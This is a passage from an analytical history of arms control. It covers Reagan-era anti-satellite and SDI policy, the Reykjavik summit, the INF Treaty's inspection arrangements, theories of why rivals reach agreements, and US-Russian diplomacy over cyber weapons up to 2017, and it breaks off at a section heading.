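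The administration's verification argument was therefore strong against a comprehensive ban but much weaker against a ban on destructive tests. Reagan's point about Soviet reconnaissance satellites explains more of his policy, because even a perfectly verified ban would have protected the satellites the United States wanted to be able to shoot down.

### Congress and the failed talks of 1984

Reagan's letter resulted from pressure by Congress, which had made $19.4 million for the new interceptor conditional on a report about arms control in space. In a separate law for fiscal year 1984, Congress barred tests of explosive or inert weapons against objects in space unless the president certified that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate a ban and that the tests were necessary for national security. The following year's law delayed any such test until at least March 1985 and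 allowed no more than three before the fiscal year ended.

On 29 June 1984 the Soviet Union offered to start talks on space weapons in Vienna that September, with a moratorium on tests and deployment from the day they opened. The administration, which had just told Congress that formal negotiations would be unproductive, now said it was ready to discuss limits on anti-satellite weapons. The certification requirement may have encouraged this change. Washington also wanted to discuss how to resume negotiations on nuclear missiles, though it said this was not a condition.

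The Soviet Union objected to combining the subjects and asked for a joint announcement that endorsed a moratorium. The United States refused to commit to one in advance. Moscow then declared that the American position made the talks "impossible" and rejected later attempts to clarify it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the real argument was over who would take the blame. Each side had offered talks on terms that favoured itself. A moratorium would have stopped the American interceptor just before its tests, after the Soviet Union had completed its own.

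In January 1985 Gromyko and Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to negotiate on space and nuclear weapons together, and talks opened in Geneva in March. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites with the new interceptor on 13 September 1985. Congress then prohibited further tests. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House blamed this prohibition for many of the programme's problems and said the United States needed the weapon to offset a Soviet monopoly. The Air Force cancelled the programme in 1988. The Soviet Union had last tested its own interceptor in 1982, so both countries limited their testing for some years without a treaty.

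### A defence that nobody had built

On 23 March 1983, between the two Soviet draft treaties, Reagan announced a much more ambitious space programme. Whelan (1983), in *Wanted*, quotes his "ultimate goal of eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme on ways to shoot down missiles in flight, including with lasers or interceptors based in space. Nobody had yet built such a defence or knew whether it would work.

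SDI gave the administration another reason to resist limits on anti-satellite weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress that directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, might be useful against both satellites and missiles. Both Soviet drafts would have banned missile defences based in space. SDI cannot explain Reagan's refusal in 1981, however, because he had not yet announced the programme.

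The ABM Treaty already banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration began to read the treaty as allowing tests of defences based on new physical principles. The Soviet Union held to the stricter reading, and the dispute became the central issue when Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik in October 1986.

### Reykjavik

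By the final afternoon, 12 October, the two leaders were exchanging texts for a ten-year agreement.

| | Soviet text | Final American text |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| Next five years | Eliminate the rest, including bombers | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
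| Testing of space-based defences | In laboratories only | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate a solution | Either side may deploy defences, unless both agree otherwise |

Reagan and Gorbachev seemed able to resolve their disagreement over which weapons to eliminate. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records Reagan saying he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev agreed, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

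Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether to confine research to laboratories. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had omitted the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan confirmed that they had. Reagan said that research started in a laboratory but then had to go outdoors. Gorbachev offered to allow mock-ups and prototypes in the laboratory and said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban the research in space. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that buying American grain would have been a favour, but that this was a matter of principle. The meeting ended without an agreement.

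Verification does not explain this failure, because neither leader argued that a ban on tests in space would be impossible to check. Gorbachev worried that the United States might test objects in space and describe them as harmless, the same problem the Shuttle had raised, but he saw this as a reason to confine all tests to laboratories.

Reagan's personal commitment explains more. He told Gorbachev several times that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. He also feared for his standing at home, where conservative critics of the Soviet Union were already attacking him. According to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, he believed Congress would not pay for a programme confined to laboratories. But in his diary, quoted by Klein, he described the decision as his own: "The price was high but I wouldn't sell."

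Reagan's statements offer less evidence that he hoped for a technical lead. He denied wanting a military advantage, offered to share the missile defence with the Soviet Union and agreed to wait ten years before deploying it. He also admitted that the United States might never build it because it might be too expensive. Gorbachev had little reason to rely on the offer to share, because a later president could have withdrawn it. Reagan was also not the only president attached to missile defence. George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002.

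Disagreement among American agencies probably mattered less. After an hour-long break, Reagan apologised to Gorbachev and remarked that Americans had trouble getting along with each other. Yungblud and Zboyev found that disputes between agencies had complicated Carter's preparations in the 1970s. But Brown and Vance had both supported preserving the option of tests in space, and Vance expected no serious objections from the agencies to his compromises with Moscow. Reagan himself refused at Reykjavik, with only his secretary of state, a notetaker and an interpreter beside him.

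### Why the Soviet Union feared SDI

Gorbachev said he could not go home and announce that the Soviet Union would cut its missiles while the United States developed a defence against them, because people would call him a fool. Reagan answered that no missiles would be left to shoot down by the time anyone could deploy the defence.

Gorbachev's concern was more reasonable than this reply suggests, because deep cuts make a modest defence more valuable. Suppose a defence can stop 1,000 warheads. It would let through 9,000 of 10,000 attacking warheads, but it could stop the whole attack if an agreement had reduced the attacking force to 1,000. Even an imperfect system could therefore have become dangerous to the Soviet Union partway through the reductions, especially if the United States left the agreement early.

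Reagan and Gorbachev also had opposite interests in testing SDI. Reagan needed tests in space to learn whether it was worth building. A ban on those tests would have kept its value uncertain, which suited the Soviet Union because it feared SDI might work. In 1984 the Soviet Union had objected to discussing missiles and space weapons together, but by 1986 Gorbachev was refusing to cut missiles unless the United States also limited SDI. He dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

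### Draft treaties and test pledges since 2008

In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in outer space, and revised it in 2014. Like the Soviet draft of 1981, it would not have banned ground-launched weapons against satellites, such as the one China had tested in January 2007. The United States rejected the treaty because of this omission and because it contained no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe found in 2023 that states had agreed to no new limits on building weapons in space since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

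In April 2022, five months after a Russian anti-satellite missile test scattered more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles. That December, 155 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a similar commitment. Russia and China voted against it, preferring a binding treaty on weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

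The American pledge resembles the test ban that Reagan's critics wanted. Other countries can check compliance without inspectors, because destroying a satellite leaves debris they can track. But the pledge is voluntary and leaves the missiles in place, and the United States made it only after destroying satellites in 1985 and 2008.

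## How the deadlock over intermediate-range missiles ended, 1979 to 1987

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty fourteen months after their meeting at Reykjavik ended without agreement. The treaty banned a class of missiles and let each country's inspectors into the other's missile bases. The Soviet Union had resisted inspectors on its territory for four decades, and in 1983 it had walked out of talks on these missiles. The order in which the two governments changed their positions helps distinguish between possible reasons for the earlier refusals.

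### The missiles and the walkout

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile on a mobile launcher that could reach western Europe but not the United States. In 1979 NATO decided to respond with two types of American missile, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile called Gryphon (Ford 2025, *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts*). The Pershing II could strike the Soviet leadership in Moscow with very little warning.

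In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. Moscow would have had to give up missiles already in the field in return for the cancellation of missiles that had not yet arrived, and it refused. When the first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

The walkout was an attempt to gain leverage, and it failed because the United States kept deploying. Talks resumed on 12 March 1985, according to a chronology declassified by the CIA (2013). Gorbachev had become Soviet leader only the day before, but Gromyko and Shultz had agreed to the new talks in January, under his predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only after the change of leadership.

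*The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), from ADST, an American oral history archive for diplomats, describes two other obstacles. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to scrap the SS-20s it had aimed at Asia, although the United States had no missiles there to trade. The Soviet Union feared that the Americans might bring old Pershing I missiles in West Germany back into service. Both problems eased in the summer of 1987, when Gorbachev gave up the Asian missiles and West Germany promised to dismantle its Pershings. Gorbachev had dropped his condition about SDI earlier that year.

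### The demand that Washington could not accept

Satellites could count missile silos, which was enough for SALT I, but Soviet crews could move an SS-20 launcher at night and hide it. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to confirm that the Soviet Union had destroyed its missiles and was not making more.

The factory that made the SS-20 was the hardest place to inspect because it also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and looked much alike from outside. An inspector who opened every canister leaving the factory would find any hidden SS-20, but would also learn a good deal about the SS-25.

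American negotiators nevertheless demanded inspection "anytime, anywhere", meaning almost free access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet officials expected inspectors to use that access to learn the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. As long as Moscow was certain to refuse, the demand posed no risk to the United States. Coe and Vaynman found that Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected to gain the moral high ground when the Soviets refused.

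By 1987 the Soviet Union was no longer certain to refuse inspections. In April Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive checks to Shultz. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, said that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, whereas his government would let them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but Gorbachev's advisers had been working on inspection proposals since before the Reykjavik summit.

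Officials in Washington now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology, advanced radar and manufacturing methods. They nicknamed their own demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have allowed Soviet inspectors to visit the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA advocated dropping on-site inspection altogether. Even experts who usually supported arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities".

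Coe and Vaynman date the American demand for inspections to the first round of talks, between 1980 and 1983. But the press articles they cite about the quarrel in Washington appeared in 1987, when a treaty was close. American officials seem not to have looked closely at the danger to their own secrets until the Soviet Union might accept the demand. A government's public demand for inspection is therefore a poor guide to how much inspection it would accept itself.

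### A gate and an X-ray machine

The treaty confined inspectors to an agreed list of sites. They first checked the numbers each side had declared, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also visit listed sites at short notice. Inspectors kept a permanent watch on what left one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk near the Urals and at Magna in Utah.

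In late 1983, just after the first talks collapsed, the Defense Department had asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates. Work on specific designs began in 1986, and the laboratory built a full-scale demonstration site. For Votkinsk, American engineers developed CargoScan, an X-ray device that measured a missile's second stage through the closed canister. The second stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 had different dimensions, so inspectors could tell which missile was inside without seeing the rest of it.

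American specialists had to explain the technology to their Soviet counterparts, who remained wary of it. After the treaty took effect, Soviet officials complained that CargoScan was collecting images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

American officials understood that these arrangements could not detect every violation. The Soviet Union might, for example, have assembled missiles at a plant that was not on the list. A complete ban made this less worrying than a numerical limit would have, because a single SS-20 seen on a road would have proved a violation, with no need to count the others. The treaty also banned flight tests, so the Soviet armed forces would have had to rely on hidden missiles they could no longer test.

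The two sides disputed verification until the last weeks. In November 1987 the Americans were still trying to exclude some of their own sites from Soviet monitoring. Their chief negotiator, Maynard Glitman, later wrote that the more certain a government became about its rival, the more it risked exposing its own secrets unrelated to the treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December.

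The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991, according to Kieninger. The Treaty Archive, a reference website, puts the Soviet share at 1,846, which leaves 846 for the United States.

### A smaller risk or new leaders?

Coe and Vaynman explain the treaty by arguing that both governments came to see the trade-off between transparency and security as mild. Their case is convincing for the United States, which replaced its demand for almost unlimited access with a short list of sites and a device that revealed very little.

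The Soviet Union had the same secrets to protect as before, but its leaders judged them differently. Several Soviet agencies concluded that earlier fears of inspection had been exaggerated. In the summer of 1986, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze began telling military leaders that the American demands were "harmless enough". At a Politburo meeting that August, General Staff chief Sergei Akhromeev objected to inspections of conventional forces in Europe. He said foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame".

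The British Admiralty had won with much the same argument about its empty stores in 1932, but Akhromeev lost the vote and was sent to discuss inspections with the Americans. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that the resistance had been mainly an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspectors could even help Gorbachev by showing him what his own armed forces and arms industry were concealing.

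The main change in Moscow was in who judged the risk. The American sensor cannot explain the Soviet change of position, because the Politburo overruled Akhromeev while engineers were still working on designs for the factory gate, and Soviet negotiators later offered access that would have made an X-ray there unnecessary. Domestic politics therefore played a larger role than Coe and Vaynman's theory allows.

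### Doubt as an opening

In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political volatility can help rivals reach an agreement, even if nobody knows where the volatility will lead. She defines volatility as a significant political change, such as a new leader or public unrest, that might alter a country's foreign policy. Such a change makes a rival less sure of its earlier beliefs about that country, whether good or bad.

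Suppose a state gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies, loses 20 if the rival cheats, and gets 0 without a deal. Inspections cause a loss of 2, partly by exposing secrets, but reduce the loss from cheating to 5.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 3.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −17 | −5.5 |

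A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat should refuse any deal. If the rival gets a new leader and the state lowers its estimate of the chance of cheating to 50 per cent, a deal with inspections becomes slightly better than none. Vaynman calls this route to a deal "risking".

The other route, "hedging", begins with rivals that expect each other to behave well. If a state sees only a 10 per cent chance that its rival will behave badly, the drawbacks of inspections outweigh their benefits, and an informal understanding may be enough. If unrest or a change of leader raises that estimate to 30 per cent, the state has reason to want some checks. Vaynman expects states that hedge to sign a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of information.

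She treats the INF Treaty as a case of risking. On 10 September 1987 Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel room to settle the remaining issues, chiefly verification. The advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had doubts about the Americans too. In late 1986 they tried to work out what the Iran-Contra scandal (over secret arms sales to Iran) and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections would mean for Reagan's policy.

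Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, also thinks that Reagan's political troubles helped, because they gave him an opportunity to close a nuclear deal and end his term on a positive note. In this simpler account, political weakness makes a leader want an agreement more, whereas in Vaynman's theory it makes the rival less certain of what that leader wants.

Vaynman's statistical evidence comes from her 2014 dissertation, which used a new data set of agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She measured volatility by changes of cabinet or chief executive and by demonstrations, riots or strikes. After controlling for other influences, she found that both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely. Their effect on the type of monitoring depended on the two states' previous relations, as her theory implies.

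These results support a link between upheaval and agreement, but they do not establish that doubt explains it. A new leader may have different aims, which would also produce more agreements after a change of leader.

Two changes of Soviet leader in the early 1980s fit the theory poorly. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982 and his successor, Yuri Andropov, died in February 1984. Neither change led to a deal, and the walkout took place under Andropov. Vaynman's claim is about averages, so these two cases do not refute it. But they suggest that Gorbachev's own views mattered, as well as the uncertainty that any new leader creates.

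### Why hawks find treaties easier to sell

An American president also needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, examines why hawkish presidents seem to win this approval more easily than dovish ones. In its formal model, the president knows whether the rival can be trusted, but most senators do not. A moderate hawk's signature reassures them because he would sign only if the cuts were safe, whereas a dove might want to cut weapons even if the rival were going to cheat.

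A dovish president can make up for this by winning the support of a hawkish senator who understands defence. In return, the president usually has to agree to more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover, a concession that Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. Other senators can still learn something from an endorsement won this way, because that senator would demand more to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

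They tested the idea on two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Result in the Senate | Main concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | Trident submarine and B-1 bomber, which the administration wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Withdrawn | Defence budget increase of about 4 per cent |
| Moscow Treaty on deployed warheads, 2002 | George W. Bush | No votes against | Very little |
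| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons |

Carter came close to winning Senate approval for the SALT II treaty. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whose judgement on defence other senators followed, wanted military spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter announced a larger increase on 12 December 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month and he withdrew the treaty.

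Two pairs are a small sample, and neither is a perfect match. Relations with Moscow were worse in late 1979 than in 1972, and Obama faced a more polarised Senate than Bush had. Kreps and colleagues also list 15 major arms control treaties since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate eventually approved them all, though it did not approve two of them until 1990. Democrats signed six, and the Senate approved four. With so few treaties, the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant.

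The INF Treaty appears in that list but is not one of the case studies. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, with 91 per cent of voting Republicans in favour. Reagan's reputation as a hawk probably helped, but it cannot explain why the deadlock ended, because he had the same reputation when the first talks failed. In the model, a president who is hawkish enough signs nothing. Before his reputation could help, Reagan had to want a treaty that Gorbachev would accept.

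### What would separate the explanations?

If lower disclosure risks were enough to produce agreement, a better inspection method should lead to a treaty even without a change of leaders. The INF case cannot test this, because Gorbachev took office while the method was still being developed. If doubt about a rival's politics was decisive, American records should show that officials expected Soviet cheating in 1983, became unsure after 1985, and then accepted a treaty because it had strong checks. The Miami meeting comes close to showing this, but a government worried only about disclosure would also have spent the last weeks of the talks arguing over inspection.

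The two theories are compatible, and Vaynman contributed to both. A government unsure of its rival needs strong checks, and a device like CargoScan makes them less dangerous to accept. On the available evidence, the change of leadership best explains why the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, and the narrower inspection plan best explains why the United States could accept them too.

Neither theory gives much weight to the American deployment. In 1981 the Soviet Union could keep its SS-20s and hope the Pershing IIs would never arrive. By 1987 the Pershing IIs were in West Germany, and only an agreement was likely to remove them. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the treaty "hugely unequal" but say Soviet leaders considered it in the national interest. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United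 States, but its missiles could not reach Washington, and in exchange the United States gave up missiles that could hit Moscow.

The Soviet refusal of 1981 is therefore consistent with a wish to keep an advantage, and Moscow became more willing to make a deal once it had lost that advantage. The deployment of American missiles does not fully explain the change, since Andropov responded to it by leaving the talks.

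### The collapse in 2019

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2017 Russia began to deploy the SSC-8, a ground-launched cruise missile that broke the treaty, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of basing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could also fire banned cruise missiles.

Good monitoring could not hold Russia to limits in the 1987 treaty that it no longer wanted, as had happened with Japan and the naval treaties in the 1930s. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, long after inspections had ended, but its protests did not persuade Moscow to give up the missile in question. The treaty had also become less attractive to both countries as states outside it, especially China, built missiles in the ranges it banned.

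Critics such as Trachtenberg can fairly cite Russia's violation of the treaty as evidence that a treaty does not end a rivalry. But the treaty had already eliminated the SS-20s and Pershing IIs, and it stayed in force for more than 27 years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The collapse also points to a drawback of narrow inspection. CargoScan exposed few secrets because its designers built it to tell one ballistic missile from another at a single factory gate. Even if the inspectors had still been at Votkinsk in 2017, they would probably have missed the SSC-8, a cruise missile from a different manufacturer.

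## The United States and a cyber weapons treaty, 1998 to 2026

Inspectors at Votkinsk could check missiles with an X-ray machine because a missile has a fixed size and still works after being measured. A cyber weapon consists mostly of code and knowledge about a rival's computers, and it may become useless once the rival learns about it. Russia has nevertheless asked for binding international rules on cyber weapons since 1998. The United States has refused under five presidents, though since 2009 it has been willing to discuss the subject and has accepted several non-binding measures.

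### What Russia proposed

American and Russian military delegations met secretly in Moscow in 1996 to discuss arms control for cyberspace, but no agreement followed. According to the New York Times article *U.S. and Russia Differ on a Treaty for Cyberspace* (2009), John Arquilla, the strategist who led the American side, said he found almost no interest within the American military afterwards and called it "a great opportunity lost".

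Two years later Russia took the matter to the United Nations. Tikk's *Cyber arms control and resilience* attributes this to Russian worries about American doctrines of information warfare and the rapid spread of computer technology. Russia wanted a binding agreement but could not win consensus for one, according to *UN Norms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The resolution the General Assembly adopted that December only invited governments to give their views. Russia proposed new texts in 2011 with China, in 2015 with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and in 2023 with a few other states, according to Lawfare.

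In March 2009 Vladislav Sherstyuk, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said a treaty should ban states from secretly planting code or circuits in another country's systems for use in a later war. Russia also wanted to apply the humanitarian rules against attacking noncombatants to cyber operations, ban deception in those operations, and give governments more control over the internet. The United States preferred police cooperation under the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. Russia refused to join that convention because it let foreign police investigate online crime across borders without first telling the local authorities.

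The United States also opposed steps much weaker than a treaty. From 2005 to 2008 it was the only country to vote against Russia's annual UN resolution. The resolution limited no weapon and mainly called for further study, so the difficulty of checking compliance cannot explain those votes.

### Weapons that lose their value when shown

An attack on a well-defended computer usually depends on a flaw in its software. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had no chance to repair. A state that finds one can keep it secret and build a weapon around it.

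Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows how a cyber weapon can stop working once it is discovered. Journalists traced it to an American and Israeli operation, which neither government has acknowledged. Stuxnet used four unrepaired flaws in Microsoft Windows to spread and take control of computers. It then reached the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed and changed it while showing the operators normal readings. A Belarusian security firm discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, and Microsoft had repaired all four flaws by the end of the year.

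A state can declare its missile silos without weakening the missiles in them, but if it declares its zero-days (secret software flaws), its rival can repair them. In 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 such flaws and found that they lasted almost seven years on average. Outsiders discovered only about 6 per cent of a given stock each year. At that rate, a state with 20 secret flaws would still have about 15 after five years, but if it showed all 20 to a rival's inspectors, it might soon have none that worked against that rival.

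Repair can be slow, however. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed a flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting, and unknown hackers published the agency's tool the following month. In May, WannaCry, a program built around that tool, infected more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the repair. A disclosed cyber weapon can therefore still work on unrepaired computers, but others can copy it, which is another reason not to disclose it.

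Even an inspector who saw the code might not be able to tell what it was for. An intruder who can read a power company's files can often shut down its equipment, so a ban on the means of attack would also restrict espionage, which no major power has offered to give up. Limits on having cyber weapons therefore fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". A rule against using them on hospitals, however, would not require anyone to hand over code.

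### Testing the American objections

For years the United States argued that nobody could draw a line between the commercial and military uses of software and hardware (Markoff and Kramer, 2009, *In Shift, U.S. Talks to Russia on Internet Security*). This is a strong argument against a ban on possessing or planting malicious code. It is weaker against rules of conduct, because the United States later accepted such rules without inspection, so long as they were voluntary. An American official could reply that an unverifiable treaty is worse than an unverifiable promise because it would bind governments that take law seriously more tightly than those that do not, but that argument is as much about the rival's honesty as about monitoring.

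American officials also said that a treaty would fail because attackers could pass as private hackers. Russia, for example, denied involvement in attacks on computers in Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, and independent observers thought nationalist sympathisers or criminal gangs might have been responsible. But the United States became much better at identifying attackers. It charged five named Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 and twelve Russian military intelligence officers in 2018. Washington did not become more open to a treaty as its methods improved, which suggests that attribution was not the main obstacle.

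Attribution is still a problem because a government may know who attacked it but be unable to prove it to others without exposing its sources. Russia and its partners now use this argument themselves, and want a rule requiring any state that accuses another of a cyber attack to provide evidence. The rule would force the United States to choose between making an accusation and protecting its intelligence.

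The American objection about censorship has the best support in the documents. Americans usually speak of computer security, the protection of machines and networks, while Russian officials speak of "information security", which also covers what people read. *At Internet Conference, Signs of Agreement Appear Between U.S. and Russia* (Markoff, 2010) quotes George Sadowsky, an American on the board of the internet's address-assigning body, as saying that the Russians "really mean state security". The code of conduct that Russia and China proposed in 2011 asked states to curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability, a clause that a government could have used against almost any foreign criticism.

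Russia pursued the same aim in the UN negotiations on cybercrime. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) reports that Moscow also sought provisions on "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities". The resulting convention instead covers hacking and fraud, and Russia plans to ratify it with reservations. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, warns that a meeting in January 2027 on a possible additional protocol gives Russia another opportunity. The American fear was therefore well founded, but other states were able to strip most of the speech offences from Russia's proposal. The United States could have answered Russia's drafts by proposing a narrow treaty on attacks against targets such as power grids, but it never did.

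American officials have not publicly said that they refused a treaty because the United States had an offensive lead, and the archives are closed. A State Department official came close in June 2009, telling the New York Times that the American approach was "defense, defense, defense" and that the Russians "want to constrain offense". The security firm Symantec later dated the first infections by one version of Stuxnet to the same month. While telling Russia that defence was enough, the United States was preparing a military cyber command and, if the reporting on Stuxnet is right, carrying out the most advanced sabotage of its kind. Russia's proposed ban on planting code for use in war would have restricted the methods behind Stuxnet, though it would not clearly have covered Stuxnet itself, which struck in peacetime.

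Russia's behaviour also fits the wish for advantage, since it began asking for limits when it thought the United States was ahead. CSIS's *Emerging Technologies and Next Generation Arms Control*, a 2019 commentary by James Lewis, describes a Russian and Chinese fear that the United States could combine cyber attacks with precise conventional weapons and space systems to destroy their nuclear forces first. Such a fear would be a sincere reason to want a treaty. The wish for advantage fits later American policy less well. Lewis already called Russia and China "near-peers" if not equals, yet the United States still opposes binding rules in 2026. It may believe that it still leads, and there is no agreed way to count cyber weapons that would show whether it does.

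### Talks without a treaty, 2009 to 2013

The Bush administration had declined to talk to Russia about military attacks over the internet and wanted the UN to handle the subject in its economic committee. In November 2009 Sherstyuk led a delegation to Washington, where he met officials from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Two weeks later the United States agreed to discuss cyber warfare in the UN's disarmament committee. In April 2010 more than a dozen Americans attended Sherstyuk's annual conference in the German resort of Garmisch, compared with one academic the year before.

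Officials told Markoff and Kramer that the Obama administration had changed course because more countries were developing cyber weapons and intrusions into American networks had multiplied. Both reasons suggest that the government felt less secure in its lead. But the change also came within a year of Obama taking office and during his "reset" of relations with Moscow, so politics may have mattered just as much.

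The shift was smaller than Russia had hoped. The United States was now willing to talk but still refused to be bound. A Russian participant described the November meeting as the opening of negotiations on a possible disarmament treaty, but a State Department official immediately disputed this. In July 2010, a UN group of governmental experts, with members from the United States, Russia and China, produced its first agreed report. A second report, in 2013, affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace.

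In June 2013 Obama and Vladimir Putin set up three channels for warning each other of a serious accident or misuse, none of which required either government to describe its weapons. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. Their nuclear risk reduction centres, which had carried notices about missiles since 1988, would also carry questions about cyber incidents. A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of the Russian Security Council.

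The working group that accompanied these links stopped meeting after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the links survived. On 31 October 2016 the White House used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Such a link can guarantee only that a message arrives. This one did, but Russian hackers had already stolen the Democratic Party's emails and passed them on.

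### Norms and a promise about theft, 2015

In July 2015 the UN experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms. States should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The norms did not provide for inspections or penalties. On 23 December, the day the General Assembly endorsed the report, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

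In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to benefit its own companies. The United States had indicted Chinese military officers for such theft the year before and was preparing sanctions. The agreement restricted a practice in which China led and left ordinary espionage alone. This suited the United States, which said it spied for national security but did not pass stolen secrets to American firms. The agreement would not have covered the theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had discovered earlier that year and blamed on China.

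Chinese hacking of companies fell for a time. The security firm FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of operating from China, reported in June 2016 that their break-ins had dropped sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. FireEye also linked the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to public exposure of Chinese operations. Some of the apparent fall may reflect better concealment, since work moved from military units to more skilled teams under the Ministry of State Security. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said the volume of theft had dropped dramatically after 2015 but that China was by then well outside the agreement.

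The understanding probably reinforced a decline that American pressure and Chinese reforms had already started. It also weakens the claim that nobody can check compliance with a cyber agreement, because private firms and American intelligence could watch the networks under attack and notice a change in behaviour, although they could not count the attacks they failed to detect.

### The breakdown of 2017

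The next group of UN experts, from 25 countries, met for the last time in June 2017 and could not agree on a report because they disagreed about how existing law applied. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm explicitly that a state could respond to wrongful cyber acts with countermeasures, could defend itself against a cyber attack that amounted to an armed attack, and had to obey the laws of war when it used cyber weapons in a conflict.

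Cuba's expert objected publicly that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. By most accounts, Russia and China shared the objection. The American expert answered that some governments seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits.

Both sides had understandable reasons. A rule allowing retaliation favours a country that can identify its attackers and strike back, as the United States can, while omitting it favours one that works through criminals or volunteers and can deny responsibility. Four days after the meeting ended, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

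In November 2018 the UN's disarmament committee approved rival proposals from Russia and the United States, according to FCW's *U.S., Russia jockey to shape new global cyber norms* (2018). The American proposal created another group of experts. The Russian one, which won 109 votes according to the Russian International Affairs Council, created a working group open to every UN member. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021. That October the two countries sponsored a joint resolution, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang after an American request, as PIR Center's *Russia’s Cyber Diplomacy* recounts. This cooperation ended the next month, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia later said that the United States had closed their bilateral channel on cybersecurity.

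### A permanent forum and the same dispute

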